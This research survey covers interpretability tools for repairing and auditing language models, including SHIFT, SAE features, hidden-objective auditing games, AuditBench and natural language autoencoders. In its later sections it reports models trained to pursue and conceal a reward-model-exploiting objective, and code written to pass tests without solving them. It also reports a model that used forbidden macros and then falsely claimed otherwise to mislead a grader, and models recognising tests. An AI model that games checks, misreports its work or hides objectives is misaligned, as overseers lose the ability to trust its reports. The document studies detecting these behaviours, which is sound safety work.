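A small number of neurons can matter to a wide range of tasks. In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) searched six open models for neurons that favour true answers. They gave each model questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, with one true and one false answer marked A and B. They used attribution to find neurons that consistently favoured the letter of the true answer, then set those neurons to zero. They also tested the edited models on TriviaQA and MMLU, which cover general knowledge. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the edit for four of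 the models.

| Model | Neurons removed | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 37 | 62.2 → 43.3 | 70.2 → 62.4 | 61.3 → 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35 | 65.7 → 58.6 | 63.5 → 62.9 | 62.1 → 62.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 181 | 58.1 → 50.0 | 63.4 → 52.1 | 45.2 → 44.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 655 | 50.8 → 49.4 | 60.1 → 59.5 | 50.8 → 28.1 |

Li and colleagues interpret the losses on TriviaQA and MMLU as evidence that the neurons represent truth in general. For someone planning a repair, these losses are side effects. The OLMo result is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' interpretation, because accuracy fell by 23 points on MMLU, almost to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, but by only one point on the benchmark used to choose the neurons.

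Perhaps many of these neurons help a model pick an option and give its letter. The selection method would favour such neurons, and the other two tests also used multiple-choice questions. Llama's 43% on a two-option test is below chance, so the edited model either preferred false answers or often failed to give a usable one. The researchers had noticed that removing too many neurons damaged a model's ability to follow instructions, and they adjusted the cut-off for each model by hand. They tried removing random sets of neurons for comparison only on TruthfulQA, where it changed almost nothing.

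Removing just 37 neurons lowered Llama's scores on both unrelated benchmarks by more than seven points. Those neurons were chosen by attribution over many questions, so they were likely to be widely useful, and removing a set chosen for its biblical labels may do less harm. But the result shows that the Bible set isn't necessarily safe to remove just because it is only 0.1% of the model's neurons.

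Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, ran a test that the Bible repair lacks, with some tasks that need the concept and others that don't. They asked Gemma-2-9B to match both professions and first names to genders and races. A strong pattern in the answers reflects stereotypes for professions but is partly real for names. A good repair would therefore reduce the skew for professions and leave the model able to recognise names. They measured the skew as KL divergence from an even split.

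Removing the features with the highest attribution on the gender-and-name task reduced the skew for professions by about 6%, and accuracy on names rose slightly, by 0.75%. An edit can therefore weaken a stereotype without losing the concept behind it. But the change was modest, and the researchers altered features only at the last token before the answer. An edit that acts on every token could do more damage. On questions about the education a profession requires, removing the features chosen by attribution made the bias worse, and features chosen by their correlation with the answers worked better. Neither way of choosing features was reliable across all the tasks, which is a reason to test each repair separately.

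### SHIFT, the best-controlled repair

The strongest evidence that people can repair a model by reading descriptions comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024). Their method, SHIFT, removes SAE features that a person judges irrelevant to a task. They tested it on a classifier that used the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to decide whether a short biography described a professor or a nurse.

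All the professors in the training biographies were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could do perfectly in training by detecting gender alone. The researchers tested it on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They used attribution to find 67 features that contributed to the classifier's answers. For each feature, they looked at the texts that activated it most and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they removed it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. They then retrained the classifier's last layer on the same biased biographies.

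| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Accuracy on the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing the 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removing them and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| After removing 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| After removing 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
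| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, and 50% is ideal. Removing the features nearly eliminated the classifier's reliance on gender, and retraining brought it close to a classifier trained on balanced data. Choosing features by human judgement also worked better for the worst-served group than choosing them automatically with access to the gender labels. This is good evidence that the descriptions were informative.

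The researchers had planned to compare features with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. This doesn't show how well SHIFT would work with labelled MLP neurons, because they worked without Transluce's labels and used a broader definition of a neuron than the one used for Llama's MLPs. They counted any single entry in the model's activation vectors, including entries of the residual stream, which have no activation function and are probably harder to interpret.

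The readers saw a feature's exemplars and its effects on the output, whereas someone using a database often sees a single phrase based only on the exemplars. The experiment was also built around gender, so it was not a blind test of Marks and colleagues' claim that SHIFT can remove a cue nobody has identified in advance.

When the team repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a much larger model, removing features alone worked less well. They removed 43 of 46 features. Gender accuracy fell to 51.5%, but profession accuracy rose only from 67.7% to 76.0%, because the removal also took away information the classifier needed for the real task. Retraining raised profession accuracy to 95.0%. Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect, so the gain depended on which features were removed.

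### Was the test too easy?

A post on the Alignment Forum, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, shows that the biographies made the problem unusually simple. Ten of the 55 features came from the SAE at the model's embedding, where each token's representation doesn't yet depend on its neighbours. Removing only these ten raised profession accuracy to 85.6% and achieved about nine-tenths of the gain from removing all 55. Removing the other 45 gave 84% accuracy, with a much lower score for the worst group.

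A word filter worked almost as well as SHIFT with retraining. The post's author deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased biographies, and then trained a classifier on Pythia's first layer that reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% for the worst group. The same filter gave only 86.5% at the layer used in the original experiment, so the choice of layer also mattered. The post's criticism applies to the dataset and doesn't show that SHIFT would fail on a harder problem, but it removes most of the reason to think that SAE features were necessary for this one.

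Deleting gendered words works only if the developer already knows that gender is the problem. Reading the features could reveal this, in which case they would mainly serve to diagnose the problem, and the repair would be a word filter.

Later researchers have mostly replaced the human reader. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge the features and scored each repair by

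*S* = (*A*repaired − *A*before) / (*A*balanced − *A*before)

Each *A* is an accuracy on the balanced set, and *A*balanced is that of a classifier trained on the intended label. The score is 1 if the repair closes the whole gap. Removal without retraining scores 0.86 in the original Pythia experiment and 0.30 in the Gemma-2-2B experiment.

Their automated version worked on both models, but the judge often failed to notice that a feature was related to a concept. Its agreement with human ratings, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, even after the team adjusted the instructions. Scores with and without the judge correlated at 0.81 across SAEs, so leaving out the judge mostly preserved the ranking of the SAEs. *SAEBench* (2025), which turned the test into a standard benchmark, drops the judge and selects features with a probe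 trained on the unwanted cue. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports 90.2% accuracy without retraining, and 88.5% for the worst group, using SAEs specialised for rare concepts. It too used balanced labels to help choose features. These later successes are evidence that removing features can work, but they don't test whether reading descriptions is a good way to choose them.

### Comparison with simpler repairs

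*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent figures for comparing SHIFT with its alternatives. It repeats the biography experiment on two Gemma models and introduces CircuitLasso, which finds candidate features by regression instead of attribution. A person still picks out the gender features. The table gives profession accuracy first and accuracy for the worst group second.

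| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 69.6% / 4.1% | 70.8% / 23.4% |
| SHIFT, no retraining | 72.8% / 43.7% | 77.1% / 67.9% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2% / 92.4% | 96.0% / 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 95.1% / 92.9% | 96.9% / 91.5% |
| Probe using a few SAE features | 90.5% / 87.5% | 95.0% / 91.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | 90.1% / 86.8% | 94.7% / 91.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.1% / 91.7% | 95.7% / 90.5% |

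The concept bottleneck is a classifier that uses only how closely a text matches each concept in a list. On the larger model, it and the simple probe come within about a point of SHIFT with retraining, and both do slightly better for the worst group. Yin and colleagues describe such results as comparable and mainly claim to have made the search faster. Finding and removing features in Gemma-2-9B took 107 seconds with their method and 908 with SHIFT, not counting the time a person spent reading descriptions.

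Without retraining, SHIFT performs far worse than every other repair on both models. SHIFT retrains on the biased biographies, so it needs no new data, but on these models it does need the retraining. The claim that label-based repair needs no training is therefore only partly true.

For chat models, prompting is the obvious alternative to steering with SAE features. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and found that prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, while SAE features were not competitive. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts this. On the same benchmark, SAE features came close to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. Jørgensen and Hansen chose and labelled the features with a supervised procedure, so poor selection may explain much of the earlier failure. But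 a supervised procedure needs examples of the concept, so SAE features lose part of their advantage over fine-tuning. And since prompting beat fine-tuning in *AxBench*, SAE features that come close to LoRA probably still do worse than a good prompt.

Both papers are about making a model express a chosen concept, which is a different problem from stopping a mistake. Nobody seems to have directly compared the repairs for the decimal error. Sandoval reported a prompt format that avoids the error on 9.8 and 9.11, but he didn't try it on Transluce's 1,280 questions. Testing that format, an instruction to treat the numbers as decimals, and the Bible-neuron ablation on those questions would take very little work.

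### When a label-based repair is worth doing

The main argument for repairing a model through labels is that it leaves a record of what changed. A reviewer can object to items on a list of 55 removed features, or restore one and measure the difference. Fine-tuning may alter millions of weights without producing such a list. The labels can be wrong, however, so the record should also include each neuron's index and measured effects.

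A second argument for SHIFT is that it may help when every available example has the same flaw, as when all the male biographies in a training set are of professors. Marks and colleagues worry about a more serious case, in which people train a model on their own approval and have no examples that separate good behaviour from behaviour that merely looks good to them. Ordinary fine-tuning can't fix this with the available data, but a person reading the model's features might still recognise the unwanted cue. This is the most persuasive argument for SHIFT, but also the least tested. The Alignment Forum post suggests trying SHIFT on probes that detect deception, or on reward models (the models that score answers during training) that favour flattery, but reports no attempt to do so.

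The decimal error, by contrast, has simple alternatives to switching neurons off. A short program can generate any number of correctly answered comparisons for fine-tuning, a developer can easily reword the prompt, and a calculator would avoid the problem altogether. Switching the neurons off only for questions about decimals would limit the side effects, but a system that can detect those questions could just as easily send them to a calculator.

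Leaving neurons off makes sense when the developer controls the model's weights, has no suitable data or prompt to fix the problem, and can show on large enough tests that little else has changed. It makes more sense for a narrow classifier than for a general chat model, because a classifier has fewer other tasks to damage and retraining its last layer takes little compute.

In most other cases, the label search is more useful for diagnosis. The developer can use its results to decide which words to filter out, which ambiguity to remove from a prompt, or what to include in new training examples. For example, if the search and the follow-up experiments point to verse numbers, the developer can fine-tune on decimals, Bible references and software versions together, so the model learns when each reading applies.

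## Auditing a model when no failure is known

Unlike the decimal investigation, an audit doesn't start from a known wrong answer. The auditor runs the model on ordinary requests, reads the labels of the neurons that fire, and looks for labels that seem out of place, such as "deception" when the model is recommending a recipe. Such mismatches are common in ordinary text, so false alarms become the main problem.

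### Why something surprising is nearly always active

Suppose an auditor counts any of the 917,504 neuron polarities in Transluce's database as surprising when it passes a threshold that it exceeds on only one token in 100,000. The expected number of surprising polarities at an average token of ordinary text is

917,504 × 1/100,000 ≈ 9.2

The neurons don't fire independently, so some tokens will have no activations with a surprising polarity and others will have dozens, but this doesn't change the average of about nine per token. A 500-token reply would have about 4,600 such activations.

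Looking only for worrying labels reduces false alarms but still leaves too many. If one label in 1,000 concerns deception, "deception" neurons will fire strongly four or five times on average per 500-token reply, even in a harmless model. To cut false alarms across the whole database to an average of one per reply, the auditor would need a threshold that each polarity exceeds on only one token in 459 million, and a real problem might never produce an activation that extreme.

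An accurate label can also cause a false alarm. A neuron labeled "deception" should fire when a user asks for the plot of a spy novel, because the label covers any text about deception, but the auditor wants to know whether the model is deceiving someone. Grouping similar labels, as Monitor's linter does, removes isolated firings. However, neurons with similar labels often fire on the same texts, so three of them firing together is much weaker evidence than three independent signs.

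The best defence against false alarms is to compare the suspect transcripts with text where the problem is unlikely. The auditor can use half of the suspect transcripts to choose suspicious labels, then count how often the neurons with those labels fire in the other half and in harmless transcripts of similar length and subject. If neurons labelled as related to deception fire in 30% of the suspect transcripts and 29% of the harmless ones, the difference is too small to suggest a problem.

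### Knowledge the model doesn't report

Transluce's write-up of Monitor includes examples in which unexpected labels seemed to reveal hidden knowledge. In one, Llama declined to say who the machine-learning security researcher Nicholas Carlini is, although neurons with labels about cybersecurity were firing. A similar example involved Antonio Torralba, a computer vision researcher. Switching off neurons with labels about not knowing things led Llama to give facts it had previously left out.

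Asking Llama to guess also worked, so the intervention wasn't necessary to get the facts. The labels could still have helped by showing the investigator that there was something to ask about.

To show that the labels reveal knowledge, the experiment needs invented names as a control. With about nine surprising polarities per token, many names will activate a neuron labelled with some profession, and a reader who knows Carlini's work will pick out cybersecurity. An investigator could take 50 real people whom Llama declines to describe and 50 invented ones, then ask someone who can't see the names to infer each person's profession from the labels. If the labels point to a clear profession just as often for the invented people, a clear profession is not evidence that Llama knows about the person. The investigator should also switch off the "don't know" neurons for the invented names. If Llama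 then writes confident biographies for them, some of its correct statements about real people may be lucky guesses.

### Tests with a planted problem

Researchers can measure how well an audit works by planting a problem in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training text included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor has to discover that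 the model is exploiting what it has learned about errors in reward models, and not only that it adds chocolate to recipes.

Three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. A follow-up by Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, replaced the human teams with language model agents that could use auditing tools. The two most important tools were interpretability and a search of the training data by meaning. According to DAIR.AI's online summary of the paper, the agent solved the auditing game in 13% of attempts, and this rose to 42% when the researchers pooled findings from several attempts.

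Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that the agent could win using features from an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with an SAE trained on text without them. They suggest that the features may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching for the incriminating documents. If so, an auditor with the training data could search it directly, and one without it would get little help from the features.

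Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, a slight preference for Russia's interests or scepticism about AI regulation. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They then trained all of the models not to admit to it, using two methods. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write up to 25,000 tokens before naming ten possible behaviours. An attempt succeeded if any of the ten was right, and the auditor had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools.

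The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. In that tool, a second language model wrote varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, without the chat format. Labelled SAE features gave little benefit for any of the four types of model. The agent received features from 50 general prompts at one layer, after another model had removed token positions where the features had no common theme.

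The features did help in one case, a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The table shows how many of 16 attempts succeeded with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| SAE features | 8 |
| Activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's activations | 14 |
| Varied openings for the model's replies | 15 |
| Varied openings for plain text | 15 |

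Labels about AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it then found the bias. If the features made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would appear in less than 1% of such comparisons. But the researchers chose this example from 56 models, and two of the more successful tools don't require access to the model's activations.

A useful label doesn't always lead to the right hypothesis. One model wrote code that passed particular tests without solving the problem. The SAE returned a closely related feature, about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this failure to use good evidence the tool-to-agent gap. A better auditor might get more from the same labels, so the results for Haiku 4.5 aren't necessarily an upper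 limit.

*AuditBench* measures detection but not false alarms, because every model has a planted behaviour and the agent always has to name ten candidates. However, one of its tools shows how an intervention can create false alarms. Steering the models towards honesty often produced false admissions of faults, and the agent wasted time on these. The agent's success rate with this tool was 22.3%, well below the rate for ordinary chat.

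In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag two benign ones. That is encouraging, but two benign models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. A method that wrongly flags 70% of benign models would still clear both 9% of the time. The saboteurs also hadn't learned to hide their behaviour, which made them easier to catch than the models in *AuditBench*.

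Simply questioning the model is therefore a strong alternative to using labelled features. The LessWrong version of *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that another agent in the project by Bricken and colleagues found 7 of 10 planted behaviours through hundreds of parallel conversations. An auditor should try questioning the model and, where possible, searching the training data before crediting a discovery to the labels.

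### A new description for each activation

A neuron's database label stays the same every time the neuron fires. In 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which write a new description for each activation. Each description covers the whole residual stream at one token and one layer, so there are no individual neurons to look up.

An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short text. The reconstructor reads only that text and tries to reproduce the vector. Training rewards the verbalizer for texts that lead to accurate reconstructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the accuracy by

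FVE = 1 − (average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²) / (average of |*h* − *h̄*|²)

Here *h* is the real vector, *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the average activation vector. The formula gives the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the average. The evaluated NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

That score doesn't measure whether the text is readable, and some early versions that lacked a suitable starting point wrote garbled text that still gave good reconstructions. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read passages and described what a language model would need to be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then added a penalty for drifting too far from ordinary language. The summaries' style persisted through the rest of training, and they may also have introduced biases.

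For an auditor, the main advantage of an NLA over a database is that it generates its description from the activation being examined. But that description is new each time and may differ between samples from the same activation, whereas anyone can test a database's fixed label on new texts and reuse the result. An NLA also outputs roughly 500 tokens per activation, so auditors can't apply it to every token of a long conversation.

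Anthropic has used NLAs to audit several Claude models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began and before any plausible clue in the prompt. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. This is a strong example because the training data independently supported what the descriptions had suggested.

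In another case, a code tool returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had already computed the answer and relied on its own result, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

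Some findings are harder to confirm. Claude Mythos Preview used a macro on a task that prohibited macros, then added a line to its code claiming that it had used none. The NLA described this as a way to mislead a grader. Anyone can check the false claim in the code, but the evidence for the motive comes from the NLA. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) mentions similar findings about graders from the audit of Claude Opus 4.8.

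### How often models seem to recognise a test

Anthropic also used NLAs to estimate how often a model recognises that it is being tested, which could make its behaviour in tests a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each reply and flagged the transcript if the description of any of them indicated awareness of a test. Anthropic's announcement of NLAs reports that this method flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, in which Claude never mentioned being tested, and 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The method flagged less than 1% of ordinary conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data.

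The method flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own use of Claude for coding. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so, as with the spy novel, the method had picked up the subject when the problem was absent. The researchers treated this 4% as an approximate noise floor. In 10 of the 16 evaluations they examined, the method flagged more than 5% of transcripts. Making the test prompts more realistic lowered the measured awareness of being tested or left it unchanged, as one would expect if the method were detecting something real.

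The percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers read. If false alarms occurred independently at each token, a 4% rate over 50 tokens would mean about 0.08% per token, and reading 500 tokens would flag 34% of the same harmless transcripts. False alarms probably cluster, so the real increase would be smaller, but figures based on different numbers of tokens still aren't comparable. Reading only 50 tokens can also miss a clear statement. In a test where Claude could resort to blackmail, its mentions of being tested outnumbered the NLA's detections, partly because the random tokens seldom fell on the sentence containing the mention.

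### The hidden objective again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model with the invented Oxford study, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that did not include the invented documents. Without access to the model's training data, agents with the NLA found the root cause 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without the NLA, even when they had other interpretability tools.

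SAE features didn't reliably raise the success rate, with or without the training data. They revealed particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not what connected them. The NLA's descriptions sometimes identified a habit as a known bias of reward models, which was the information the agent needed. However, the NLA didn't significantly increase the number of separate habits agents found.

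Prior knowledge of the model helped the NLA. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work on the same model had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs from a later layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the earlier rules undervalued it. They settled on the new rules before grading all the runs, but the change may still have favoured the NLA.

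Searching the training data remained a very effective alternative. Agents that could search only the first-stage training text, which contained the invented documents, often found them almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help them. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they looked mainly in the later stages, and the NLA did help this group.

A success rate of 12% per attempt may be enough if the auditor can make many attempts. Ten independent attempts would have a 72% chance of producing at least one success. But the auditor would also have about nine unsuccessful reports, some probably wrong but persuasive, and would need another way to tell which report to believe.

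### How reliable the new descriptions are

NLA outputs often contain false claims about the text the model has read. In one case, the verbalizer's output included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often right than claims about details, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. Readers can check these claims against the text, but they can't do the same for claims about what the model is planning or trying to hide, which may be wrong at a different rate.

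Reconstruction quality is only a weak signal that an account of an activation contains a false claim. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared the true account of an activation with alternatives. When the alternatives described other activations, the true account scored better in all 320 comparisons, drawn from 40 conversations. When they were fluent versions of the true account with one, two or four claims falsified, it scored better in only 56% to 64% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. An NLA's account can therefore contain enough information to identify the right activation and still include a false statement that the scoring barely detects, which in an audit could be the accusation of deception.

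In an evaluation from November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing tested NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One part of the evaluation improves on the Carlini example because the right answers are known for hundreds of texts. They asked Qwen to infer a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language, first from the text and then from NLA descriptions of its own activations. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording of the question, so its activations contained information about the writers that ordinary questioning didn't bring out. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when given the text alone, so an auditor who only wanted to know about the writer could have asked a stronger model.

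In a second test, Qwen had to look up facts with a broken tool. The researchers kept the cases in which it reliably invented an answer without admitting it. They checked whether NLA descriptions of the invented answer contained phrases such as "mock license records". The check wrongly flagged about 1% of transcripts without fabrication. Even that rate can be too high for a rare problem. If a model invents something in one reply in 1,000 and the method catches every case, 1,000 replies will produce one true alarm and about ten false ones. Results on this test varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use it to compare versions of the method.

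Bazzani and Mossing found that NLAs made substantially fewer false claims after a short final stage of training in which Opus 4.8 rewarded claims it could verify. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions avoided false claims by becoming vague. Longer training didn't always help. All the scores rose during the first 100 steps, but those for identifying a book's period and a plausible method behind a mathematical answer later fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. A higher FVE therefore doesn't guarantee a better auditing tool.

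NLAs seem especially weak at explaining why a model behaved as it did. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested explanations by editing prompts. In one example, a model misstated the range of a function, and renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed how often it made this mistake. The researchers counted an edit as influential if it changed the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as not influential if it changed the rate by 15 or less. Bazzani and Mossing report that NLAs gave no advantage over reading the transcript alone in predicting which edits mattered. An auditor can use an NLA to decide which edits to try, but still has to test whether those edits change the behaviour.

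### A text detector built from labelled features

Auditing is easier when the system has one narrow task and its features all have tested labels. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built such a system to distinguish AI-written text from human-written text. They took SAE features from four layers of Gemma-2-2B and had a language model label each one. To test each label, they had the model use it to predict how strongly the feature would fire on 50 documents, then scored the feature by the rank correlation between the predicted and actual levels. They kept only features that scored above 0.7 and trained a classifier that adds up a weighted contribution from each.

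The detector's classifier never receives features without good labels, so they have no effect on its final decision. In a chat model, such features still affect the answer, a problem auditors can't avoid. Filtering out these features didn't necessarily make the detector less accurate. On one unfamiliar collection of texts, the best version with the filter scored 95.3 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, compared with 85.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned version of Gemma.

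The detectors were almost perfect at identifying AI-written peer reviews of research papers, which made the researchers suspect that they relied on superficial cues. The labels supported this. One feature, labelled as double colons after bold section headings, fired on 11 human reviews and 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o. Another, for opening square brackets, fired on 7 human reviews and 22,541 by Llama. A change in the prompt could remove either pattern. Other features concerned word choice, such as "seem" and "seems", which were much more common in human reviews. Dugan and colleagues think formatting cues can be legitimate, since a habit that persists across contexts may be good evidence. The labels let the detector's owner decide whether each feature is legitimate.

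The labels were also tested causally by changing the text. For each active feature, a language model received the label and rewrote the document to remove only what the label described. If the label is right, the detector's score should change by about as much as the feature had contributed. The correlation between the expected and actual changes was between 0.69 and 0.81 on peer reviews, and between 0.36 and 0.62 on a more varied collection. Keeping only features with high label scores raised the correlation in every case.

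Unlike ablation, this test shows whether a person could use the label to change the result. It is less precise, because removing one pattern can disturb others. In the worst case, the targeted features changed by 0.25 on the researchers' scale and the other features changed by 0.22. In the best case, the targeted features changed by 0.74 and the others by 0.14.

To test whether the lists of features left out anything important, the researchers gave a language model the active features and asked it to make AI-written documents look human-written. After three rounds, this changed the detector's classification of 60% to 100% of the documents. Simply asking for the text to sound more human never changed more than 8.7%. The lists therefore cover much of what the detector uses, but anyone who has them can use them to evade it.

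Even these labels were often too broad. In an informal check, the researchers had language models turn some of the labels into exact search patterns. About half of the patterns matched their features almost perfectly, but the rest also matched text that didn't activate the feature. An AI detector can affect whether a student is accused of cheating, so anyone reviewing its decision should look at the words that activated the feature as well as its label.

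### What an audit report should state

An audit report needs to give readers enough information to judge both the problems it found and the ones it could have missed.

| What to state | What readers can judge from it |
|---|---|
| The exact model, the layers covered, and the source and scores of the labels | Which parts of the model the search could reach |
| Every search and threshold, including those that found nothing | How many chances there were for a false alarm |
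| The texts examined, and how many tokens of each | Whether the results apply to the model's intended use |
| The alarm rate on ordinary text and on models with no planted problem | How many of the alarms are probably false |
| The detection rate for planted problems of a similar kind | How much a clean result means |
| Results from plain questioning and a training-data search with equal effort | Whether the labels added anything |
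| The interventions or prompt edits used to confirm each finding, with controls | Whether a suspicious label corresponds to real behaviour |
| What the auditors knew beforehand | Whether they could have found the problem without hints |

The detection rate matters most when the audit finds nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the method finds such objectives 15% of the time without false alarms. After a clean audit, the chance is still 0.10 × 0.85 / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90), or about 8.6%. With a detection rate of 90%, it would fall to about 1.1%. A report containing only "we found no evidence of deception" could describe either audit.

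The number of transcripts also limits what a clean result can show. If an auditor examines 300 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no problem, they can be 95% confident that the problem occurs in less than 1% of transcripts, provided that the method catches every case. If it catches only half of them, the limit is about 2%. Neither figure covers kinds of use that weren't in the sample, or a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

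For each problem it reports, the audit should include the full text, the token where the neuron or feature fired, and the original label or description. Readers can then check whether the label fits and whether a harmless explanation is more likely. If transcripts are too private to publish, the auditors can let an independent reviewer examine them and report how often the reviewer agreed.
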